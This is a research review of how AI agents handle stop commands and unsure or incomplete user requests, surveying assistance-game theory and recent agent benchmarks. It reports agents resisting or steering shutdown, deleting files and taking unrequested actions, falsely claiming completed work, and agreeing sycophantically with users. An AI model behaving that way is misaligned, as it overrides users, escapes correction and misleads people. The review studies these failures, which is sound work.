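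A rule that an agent must always stop when told does the most harm when stopping is itself dangerous. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and a car should not stop dead on a motorway because a toddler in it says to. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to an autopilot, which is safe to switch off because a qualified pilot can take over. For a software agent, "stop" should therefore mean moving to the nearest safe state and starting nothing new. The toddler is a different problem, because the car should check whether the passenger has any authority over it, not how sure the passenger is.

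An agent that obeys every stop command can still influence whether it receives one. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues treat the command as given and leave such manipulation over time for future work. A coding agent could avoid a veto by deleting the table first and mentioning it afterwards, when a doubtful user can no longer stop it. The safeguard must therefore also require agents to tell users about an action while the users can still prevent it.

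## Assisting someone who is still learning what they want

In the off-switch game and most other assistance games, the human knows the payoff from the start, though they may choose badly or communicate poorly. This leaves out people who still have to find out what they want, such as a user who can't say whether they prefer long or short weekly reports until they have read a few of each. Some models cover such users, and they lead to different conclusions about when an agent should follow a request.

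### A goal that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The human's goal, θ, stays the same throughout the game.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human whose θ is 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips but should still make one of each, because the robot will respond by making 50 of each. Those are worth 50 together, while 90 paperclips would be worth about 47.

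Someone who has never used either item might also make one of each, to try them out, and the robot would again make 50 of each. If this person would have come to value paperclips at 0.9, that output is worth 50 to them, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The robot treats their ignorance as near-indifference because every human in the model knows θ.

The assumption makes these games much easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the human's full knowledge to reduce the problem's complexity by an exponential factor. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled assistance games up from fewer than 20 possible goals to more than 10^400, with an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft.

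A standard trial-and-error method learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate one.

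Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others. This works because the participants knew what they were building. The people whose games Laidlaw and colleagues recorded to create the simulated human knew too, because they saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint. Someone designing the house as they went might remove one block just to see how a lower wall looked, and the assistant might well take down the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train chat assistants this way, but a language model would play a user with a set task, so their proposal still assumes that users know what they want.

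### When only the user feels the reward

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped the assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average payoffs, and has to balance trying new ones against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

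1. The person suggests an option, based on what they have received before and how much they liked it.
2. The machine sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The machine never learns how good it was.

With weekly reports, the user asks for a long or short one, the agent decides which to send, and only the user knows whether it was useful. Chan and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total value lost by not always delivering the best option:

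regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μ of the option delivered)

Here μ is an option's average value and μ* is the average value of the best one.

A user who knows what they want but sometimes asks for the wrong thing is easy to help. Suppose there are two options and the user asks for the better one with probability f, where f is more than one half. The agent always delivers the option with the most requests so far. Chan and colleagues' proof implies that even if the game never ends, the average number of wrong deliveries is at most

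1 / (√f − √(1 − f))²

That is 12 if f is 0.7 and about 200 if f is 0.55. By contrast, someone who learns about the options from scratch must keep checking the alternatives, so their regret can keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### How following the majority of requests locks in a mistake

The same rule can fail permanently when the user is still learning. Chan and colleagues proved this for a "greedy" learner, who always asks for whatever has the best average so far.

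In an invented example, short reports are always worth 0.5 to the user, who knows this. Long reports are worth 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, so they average 0.8, but the user has never had one and is curious. The agent sends whichever kind the user has requested most often, and follows the latest request if there is a tie.

| Week | User asks for | Requests so far (long, short) | Agent sends | Value to user | User's average for long reports |
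|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 1, 0 | Long | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Short | 1, 1 | Short | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Short | 1, 2 | Short | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Short | 1, 3 | Short | 0.5 | 0 |

The first long report happens to be bad, as one in five are. The user never asks for another, so they never learn that it was unusual, and they lose an average of 0.3 a week from then on. After a year they have asked for 51 short reports and one long one, so an agent that judged confidence by consistency would conclude that they are very sure they want short reports.

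A purely greedy user would have got stuck even without an agent, so the agent does more harm when the user stays a little curious. Suppose a user asks for a long report in about one week out of ten. Without the agent, they would eventually receive some good ones and change their mind. But once short reports are well ahead, the agent treats these requests as slips and sends a short report anyway, so the user never gets the evidence that would correct their mistake.

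### Users who switch after every disappointment

Other users are easy to help because they change their minds so often. A "win-stay, lose-shift" user asks for the same option again after a good result and a different option after a bad one. This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, they choose the worse one a quarter of the time, however long they continue.

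An agent can nevertheless help this user as well as possible. Write a for the option it delivered last time and h for the user's new request:

- if h = a, the last result was good
- if h ≠ a, the last result was bad

The agent can therefore work out every payoff and run the best available learning strategy itself, treating each request as a rating of the last delivery. Chan and colleagues proved that the user and agent can then match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit problem where each result is either good or bad. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the assisted user had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 for the best strategy without assistance.

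How well the agent chooses depends on how much the person's requests reveal about which option is best. With N options, keeping the agent's chance of choosing wrongly to at most ε requires the requests to contain at least (1 − ε) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about the best option. For 16 options and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits. Across the simulated strategies, those with more informative requests in the first five rounds tended to have lower regret (a correlation of −0.82).

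A reversal therefore doesn't always mean that the user is undecided. A win-stay, lose-shift user repeats a request after a good result and changes it after a bad one, so each reversal shows that the last result was bad. An agent should check what the user experienced between the two requests before it concludes that they are undecided.

### The wrong model of the user

The agent has to know how the user learns in order to interpret their requests. Chan and colleagues trained assistants for one kind of user and tested them with others. The table shows how much the assistants changed the user's total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance.

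| Actual user | Assistant trained for this user | Assistant trained for a greedy learner | Assistant trained for someone who knows their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with some random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
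| Knows their preferences, with some slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

Treating a learner as knowledgeable can leave them worse off than having no assistant, while treating a knowledgeable user as a learner loses most of the benefit of assistance. If a user is either the greedy learner in the table's first row or the knowledgeable one in its last, these figures imply that the agent should assume they are learning when the chance of that is above about 17%. Assuming the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. An assistant trained for the third kind of user in the table reduced the greedy learner's reward by 2.18.

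All of these users were simple algorithms. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) paired real people with bandit-playing agents and found that an agent's performance alone did not necessarily predict how well the team would do. People seemed to do better with agents that explored in ways similar to their own. This also suggests that an agent needs to know how its user learns.

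### Giving people what they did not ask for

A machine can prevent lock-in by making sure the person tries every option. Chan and colleagues proved that this works if the person asks for the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The machine keeps trying each option, at increasingly rare intervals, and otherwise delivers the one requested most. The average regret per round then falls to zero.

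A similar pattern appeared in a variant where the assistant moves first and either acts or lets the person choose. The assistant trained for a learner first explored by picking options evenly, so that the person could form a good estimate of each. It then observed which ones the person chose, and finally chose the apparent best option itself. The assistant trained for a knowledgeable person never explored on the person's behalf.

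So the machine does better by sometimes overriding the person, including early on, when it knows least about them. But in the model, people don't mind when a request is refused, since only the delivered option affects their reward. A real user who asks for a short report and receives a long one may be annoyed or stop trusting the agent. Choices in the model also have no lasting consequences, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A user can try long reports for a week and then switch back, but permanently deleting a payments table can't be undone.

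Because a report takes little effort to produce, the agent can often get the same benefit without overriding the user. It could send the short report as requested and attach a long version, or ask whether the user wants to try long ones for two weeks. It could also ask how useful the last report was, which would reveal the payoff that the agent can't observe in the model. However, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that very few users of recommendation systems give detailed feedback.

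### What a new user's "yes" means

Yao and colleagues come closer than Chan and colleagues to modelling how sure a person is. Their user has a confidence interval for each option:

average enjoyment so far ± √(Γ / n)

Here n is the number of times the user has accepted the option, and Γ depends on how willing they are to explore. The user rejects an option only if its whole interval lies below another option's interval. They accept everything else, including options they know almost nothing about.

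An acceptance from a new user is therefore weak evidence that they like something, while a rejection is much stronger evidence that they don't. This makes learning slow. Cutting the chance of picking the wrong favourite from 10% to 1% would take roughly twice as many rounds for a system that could see how much people enjoyed each item. Yao and colleagues proved that it takes roughly ten times as many for a system that sees only these users' decisions.

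An agent should probably treat a new user's "sure, that format is fine" the same way. Experience with other formats may not help much. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) assumes that people judge an item accurately only after trying similar ones, so a user who has worked with sales reports for years could still be a beginner with security audits.

### Goals written in plain language

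Bandits have a fixed set of options, but a user talking to an agent can want almost anything. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) proposed open-universe assistance games in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. These games replace the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after the agent asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

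Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a method called GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue). It uses language models for each step:

1. After each exchange, a model proposes several new lists of goals that might describe what the user wants, including goals the user hasn't mentioned.
2. A model compares pairs of lists and says which fits the conversation better. The winner gets two points for and the loser two against. If both are equally likely, each gets one point for, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one against.
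3. GOOD turns each list's points into a Beta distribution. The mean is (points for + 1) / (all points + 2).
4. The agent acts on lists with a mean of at least 85% and a variance of at most 0.02. It can ask the user about the others, and it drops lists that lose too often.

A list with no losses needs three outright wins to pass, which gives it a mean of 7/8. A simpler version asks a model to pick the most likely list.

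The percentage measures how well a list compares with its rivals in a language model's judgement, which is weak evidence of how sure the user is. Suppose someone can't decide between a lemon cake and a chocolate one. If each cake's list beats two others and the two tie with each other, both have five points for and none against, which gives a mean of 86% and a variance of 0.015. The agent would treat both as certain and might buy the ingredients for two cakes.

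Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. People recruited through the site Prolific rated some of the results against the user profiles that the simulated users followed.

| What people rated | Agent with full conversation history | GOOD with pairwise comparisons | GOOD with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping basket | 65% | 75% | 77% |
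| Shopping conversation | 69% | 76% | 72% |
| Robot's actions | 44% | 63% | 62% |
| Robot's conversation | 67% | 87% | 89% |

Language models judged the main experiments, including all the coding tasks. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the agents without goal tracking on the final task, at a slightly higher cost per round. This comparison favours GOOD because it uses the best of seven configurations in each domain. The judges also weren't always reliable. For the robot's actions, they scored the pairwise version at 76% and the prompt version at 48%, while people rated the two about equally.

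A separate test suggests that the hardest part is thinking of the right goal. On 30 multiple-choice questions, when the candidates included the correct answer, pairwise comparison always found it and simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the models had to generate the candidates themselves, every method was right about a third of the time.

The experiments also didn't include users who were still working out what they wanted, which is the case the theory is meant to address. Ma and colleagues cite Slovic's work on preference construction, but their simulated users had fixed profiles, such as a marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake, and instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. GOOD therefore had to discover preferences that already existed.

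### Preferences that change between rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) allows the human's preference to change every round. Over a long enough game, its algorithms for the human and the assistant earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

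The human still sees their current preference at the start of each round, so they are never unsure of it. The sequence of preferences is also fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot affect what the human wants later.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that without this second condition, no learning method is guaranteed to eventually do as well as the best fixed pair of strategies. In a simple case, the human has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the assistant has to guess the preference. With hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. But an opponent who picks each new preference after studying past play can limit the pair to being right half the time. The pair then falls short of the best fixed code by at least a sixth of the possible reward, however long they play. This does not rule out a guarantee of 63%, which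 is a lower target. The proof also assumes that the opponent is trying to defeat the pair. People whose tastes shift in response to an assistant are presumably less hostile, and the proof does not show how well an assistant could do with them.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a benchmark for language models, also lets the user's intent change from turn to turn. But at each turn the intent specifies a definite task and constraints, and the agent only has to track the changes.

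### Adding the user's doubt to the model

None of these models gives the agent an explicit estimate of how sure the person is. Chan and colleagues come close, since an exact solution to their game would track the person's internal state, and for some simulated learners that state is a set of probabilities. In practice, they trained a neural network whose only inputs are requests and deliveries. The user in Yao and colleagues' model has confidence intervals, but the system never estimates them. It collects enough acceptances to rely on the user's later rejections.

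The models also leave out preferences that the agent changes. In the assistive bandit, sending long reports teaches the user how useful they are, but can't make the user like them more. Open-universe games could in principle include such influence, because the goals can change after the agent acts. But if the reward counts satisfied goals, an agent that could influence users' goals would gain by steering them towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

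An agent could roughly estimate some users' confidence from its own delivery records. The user who got stuck on short reports had seen only one long one. If they had started out thinking every success rate for long reports was equally likely, one failure would still leave a 25% chance that long reports were better on average. The agent can calculate this without interpreting any hedges, and it would have good reason to offer another long report despite 51 requests for short ones.

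## How current agents treat tentative and incomplete requests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that current agents often go ahead when a request is incomplete, or when the user has only asked a question. The tests show much less about how agents respond when users are unsure about their own requests. In nearly all of them, the user has a definite goal and the researchers hide part of it from the agent, so an agent that does the wrong thing has guessed wrong about something the user had already decided. A few experiments vary only how sure the user sounds, but they measure whether a model agrees with the user, not what an agent does.

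### Questions taken as orders

To make the conditions realistic, Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset and cut each one off partway through. A language model then played the user for up to three more exchanges, asking only questions such as "how do we deploy this?" and "why is this slow?". The same model separately judged whether the agent had edited, created or deleted a file anyway. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did so in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

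In one session, the user asked why the agent had made a program fall back silently instead of failing, and whether this would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, adding a change the user had never mentioned. In another session, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it.

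The rates probably overstate the harm. A person who checked ten of the sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts disagreed with the judge on three, and in all three the agent had edited only comments or documents. Weighted to the full set of sessions, this means the person would have confirmed about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, though ten sessions are too few for a precise figure. The agents were continuing sessions that a different model had begun, which may have affected their behaviour, and none of them was a Claude model.

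Most of these questions don't express doubt about a goal. A user who asks why a function is slow may be quite sure they want an explanation. Questions about feasibility are closer to tentative requests, since people often ask them before deciding whether to make a change. However, the rates combine every kind of question.

One transcript suggests that an agent can mishandle an ambiguous request even after recognizing the ambiguity. The user had asked whether there was a better way to handle the project's builds, and Kimi K3's reasoning included the remark "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". The reasoning also included the possibility that the user wanted only an explanation and some options, but the agent then edited the file. People do phrase orders as questions, so it was reasonable to think the user might want a solution. But unlike the edit, a description of the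 options would have been useful whichever the user meant.

### Guessing at scope

An agent is overeager when it pursues the user's goal by taking actions the user hasn't authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted all five when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

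Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included text stating what the user had authorised. The table shows how often Claude Code, running on each of three models, took at least one overeager action.

| Model running in Claude Code | Authorised scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

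The most striking result, the rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, therefore comes from Claude Code running another company's model on a small, hand-picked set of scenarios. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which varies five features at once, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. When Qu and colleagues regenerated the small set with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

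A larger difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands tends to stop and ask before continuing. This caution did not seem to make agents less useful, since OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks on average and Claude Code about 70%.

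These results don't cover users who doubt their own instructions. The person who wants a tidy folder is sure of that but hasn't listed the files to keep. The results show that agents respect limits better when someone states them. If the same is true of doubt, unsure users would be at a disadvantage, because they often don't mention their doubt.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the wording of requests more systematically. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task in software operations, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, each based on a real incident or on a tool's documented behaviour. Every task has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the user states the intended action, how precisely the user identifies the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. Only the wording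 changes, so the right action is the same in all 32.

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in five combinations of model and harness, with permission prompts turned off. The table shows how often the agents acted.

| What varied | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the intended action | 72.3% | 58.5% |
| Precision of the target | 70.9% | 59.5% |
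| Possible damage | 65.5% | 64.0% |

Vagueness made the agents only slightly more cautious, and the prospect of serious damage made almost no difference. An agent that compared expected values would respond strongly to possible damage. This test was weaker than the other two because it used only two levels of damage, but caution barely changed between them in any of the five combinations.

When the agents did act, they often overstepped by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task needed. This happened in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination, or 27% to 46% of all runs. Vague targets reduced accuracy the most. When the target was precise, 67.9% of the agents' actions were exactly right, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest, such as "the old one" when several things were old. A vague statement of the intended action lowered the share of exactly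 right actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Of the three features, clarity of the intended action is the most similar to user confidence. At the vaguest level, the agent has to judge whether the user would want it to act now. But every task has a single intended action, so the user always knows what they want, and an agent would be wrong to interpret vague wording as doubt. Most of the agents' questions were about missing targets. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents had nothing specific to ask about when the intention was vague. An agent might have the same problem with an undecided user.

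The models in UnderSpecBench are small or fairly old. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version gave full information, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs.

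| Information given to the agent | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

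The last row looks alarming partly because it measures whether agents can guess an unstated rule. In one task, Huang and colleagues deleted the sentence that told the agent to keep away from certain protected material, but still counted using that material as a violation. The scoring in the rows on goals is also harsher than it looks. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted failed the task.

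Of the five models compared, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often when given full information, but ranked fourth and fifth when part of it was ambiguous or missing. Developers therefore can't assume that the agent that does best on fully specified tasks will also do best on incomplete ones.

### Missing the intended task

These benchmarks all measure the final result, so they can't easily separate failure to understand a request from failure to carry it out. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding alone. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of decision-making in which the agent can't see part of the world's state, in this case the user's task.

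Each test begins with a fully specified task, such as buying a particular toy excavator. A simulated user, who knows the task, opens with a vague request like "I need something to keep him busy". The conversation can last up to 15 turns, and the model can end it at any point to start work. The researchers then check whether the model ranks the original task first among 15 similar candidates. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

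With the vaguest opening requests, 14 models identified the right task 22% of the time on average in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. Some models did much better in particular domains, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 61% in coding and a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model reaching 54% in shopping. Each model began work after a similar number of turns in all three domains. GPT-5.4 took one or two turns, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model took six to nine. Dai and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning turned off or as low as possible, so the same models might do better in normal use.

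People who took the model's place were right 48% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to the models' 22% to 32%, because the people handled only shopping, with five products, and the simulated user gave them a much more concrete opening request. In that easier condition, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9% and a typical model scored about 25%. The standard errors are about 7 points for the people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so the gap between them could be due to chance, but the gap between people and a typical model is more convincing.

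People's advantage seems to have come from asking the user better questions. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the human conversations and asked them to identify the product, the typical model's score rose from about 25% to 49.5%.

Like an undecided person, the simulated user becomes able to describe the task more specifically as the conversation goes on, but the task itself never changes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't capture real uncertainty about a task, changes of preference or contradictions. When they replaced it with real people to check its realism, those people were also describing a known task. The study therefore shows that models are poor at finding a goal that already exists, but it doesn't test how they would treat someone who doesn't have one yet.

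*SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the dataset that Lim and Neo drew on, sorts real coding sessions by how the user behaved. In 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote all the code, and 8.0% of the others, the user was a "mind changer" who redirected the goal partway through. The most common type of user had a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. The share of mind changers is only a rough guide to how common doubt is, because users can be unsure without changing course, or change course because of something the agent discovered.

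### Inventing a preference

A user's stated preferences may also not be enough for an agent to decide what to do. Suppose a user ranks four improvements to a database in this order: faster searches, smaller backups, clearer names and fewer duplicate records. The agent has time for only two, and must do either the first and last or the middle two. The ranking doesn't determine which pair the user would prefer, because faster searches rank above both middle items and fewer duplicates rank below both.

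In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b a person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles the person preferred. The models were nearly always right when one bundle was better item by item. But when the ranking didn't show which bundle the person preferred, they said so in at most 20% of their answers, and usually in none.

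Instead, the models almost always chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the first letter counts most. Some people do choose this way, but nothing in the ranking showed that this person did. The models applied the rule without comment in 70% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of ranking, and described it as an assumption in at most 17%. They followed it even when the choice was between one highly ranked item and 20 lower-ranked ones.

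Hosseini and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Offering "not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice answer helped in some tasks. In one of them, though, it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that answer when the preferences did settle the question.
- Examples and instructions not to make assumptions failed to fix the problem reliably.
- Letting the models write and run code removed the errors that came from long lists. On the undecidable bundles, however, their answers were always wrong, because they wrote the lexicographic rule into the program.

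The failure with code is the most worrying for agents. A user who asks for the best combination of features might receive a script and a clear recommendation without learning that the script contains a rule they did not choose about their priorities.

Of the studies of incomplete requests, this one comes closest to the case of an undecided user. Benavoli and colleagues proposed letting people say that neither of two options is better, but that would achieve little if the agent then filled the gap with its own rule. The experiment still doesn't involve doubt directly, because the ranking doesn't show whether the person has no view about the two bundles or has one that nobody asked for. The models rarely considered which was true, because they didn't report that anything was missing.

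### Agreeing with users who sound sure

An agent could also fail in the opposite way, by giving too much weight to a user's confidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards whatever the user seems to think. Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran early controlled experiments on it by varying the prompts, and traced its origins to the preference data that developers use for training. More recent work tests whether the effect depends on how sure the user sounds.

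*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared different ways of putting the same view to a model. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the study tested 440 variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models agreed more when the view was put as a statement than as a question, and more still when the user expressed conviction, for example by writing "I'm convinced". Rephrasing statements as questions reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%.

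Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured the effect of certainty at three levels, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". They took moral disputes from Reddit, pairs of answers to compare, and contested yes-or-no questions, and added a hint in one direction or the other. Their score is

S = log₁₀ (P(answer A | hint towards A) / P(answer A | hint away from A))

so a score of 0 means that the hint has no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model gives answer A ten times as often when the user hints at it. On the Reddit disputes, when the hint took the form of a command, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.27 at low certainty, 0.51 at medium and 0.64 at high. In other words, a hesitant hint made the answer about 1.9 times as likely as the opposite hint did, and a certain one about 4.4 times. Scores also rose with certainty in most of the other tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on the contested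 questions, where it tended to lean away from users who sounded certain.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a more complicated pattern in 106 models, the newest from early October 2026. Each model gave one-word answers about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. The user either asked a neutral question or made a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?". Each test covered both options, so a model's own preference cancelled out. The table shows how often the models said yes, on average.

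| Form of the question | Neutral | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with this? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The models agreed more with the tentative user than with the confident one in all three forms, and nearly every model followed this pattern. Part of the reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which is true of both names. In the last row, which largely avoids this reading, the gap is smaller, at 21 points, and comes mostly from the models' resistance to "right?".

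That resistance is stronger in newer models. On questions about which choice was better, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes 4 points more often after "right?" than after the neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol answered yes 28 points less often. Claude Fable 5 answered yes 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?".

Parikh also tested prompts that stated the user's commitment outright, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" These raised agreement by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models, which is consistent with the studies in which certainty increased agreement. Newer models seem to have learned to resist one way of seeking approval, but they still go along with someone who says they have made up their mind. They also go along with someone who is only "leaning toward" an option. Of the 17 models in an earlier batch that resisted "right?",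 15 agreed with a leaning user at least as often as with a neutral one.

Parikh's results are the best evidence so far about how models treat doubt, and they are not encouraging. When both options were named, the models agreed with the tentative user an average of 59% of the time across the two options. The two rates add up to about 118%, so a model given both versions of the question would call both options the better choice in at least 18% of cases. In those cases, an undecided user would get approval for whichever option they happened to suggest. This tendency seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In four open models whose developers published the intermediate stages, the gap between responses to "maybe?" and "right?" was absent at the start of that training and present at the end.

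The models gave only one-word advice, whereas an agent working normally could explain the case for each option. But if an agent readily agrees with tentative suggestions and also, as OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.1 instructed, acts on whatever it agrees with, then "we should drop the old payments table, maybe?" could lead it to delete the table.

An agent can reasonably give some weight to a user's certainty. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence that a rational model should take into account to some extent, and counts only excessive influence as an error. An agent has more reason to rely on users' certainty when they describe their own wishes. Someone who is certain that they want a database table deleted knows best what they want, but may not know whether any program still reads from the table.

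Bhalla and Gligorić tested ways to reduce sycophancy and found that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic made some models worse. Having the model work out what it would say if the user had hinted at the opposite view brought most sycophancy scores close to zero at every level of user certainty. Their questions concerned moral blame, the quality of answers and public controversies, where ignoring the user's tone is sensible. No user in the tests expressed certainty about what they themselves wanted, so the results don't show whether the second method would make an agent ignore that kind of certainty too.

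### Firm and tentative instructions for real work

No study described here compares how an agent handles firm and tentative versions of the same task. Two come close. One, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), examined how wording affects how well agents follow a software project's standing policies. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct policies, 77.2% of policies that came with a reason, and 64.2% of conditional ones. In a further comparison of four agent-model combinations, three also followed conditional policies less often than direct ones, and the fourth followed fewer than 1.5% of policies regardless of wording.

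The agents may have taken the conditional wording as a sign that the policy mattered less. They may also have misjudged whether the condition applied, which is unrelated to how firm the policy sounded. Lower compliance might be wise with a tentative request, but it is a mistake here because a project's policy is a settled decision even when it begins with "if".

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tests how agents respond to a confident user. The user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts, and the test records whether the agent goes along without mentioning the contradiction. In six replies each, Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this, while OpenAI's Codex did it every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in all six replies in one harness and in three of six in another. Six replies are very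 few, and the test had no hesitant user for comparison, so the agents that didn't mention the contradiction may have been deferring to the user's confidence, or they may have done the same with a hesitant user.

Researchers could easily adapt the existing benchmarks to test directly whether tentative wording changes what agents do. They could give agents the same database and access, and ask some to "drop payments_2019" and others to "maybe drop payments_2019". To test whether agents are right to change their behavior, researchers would also need to know which users were really unsure, which they could arrange by giving simulated users a settled or unsettled view in advance.

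## Choosing between acting, asking and taking a reversible step

An agent that receives a tentative request can act on it, ask about it, or take a smaller step that it can undo. A standard way to decide whether to ask is to estimate the question's value of information, a concept from decision theory that researchers have begun to build into agents. Nearly all of their methods assume that the user knows the answer. If the user might not, asking is worth less, and a reversible step is often better.

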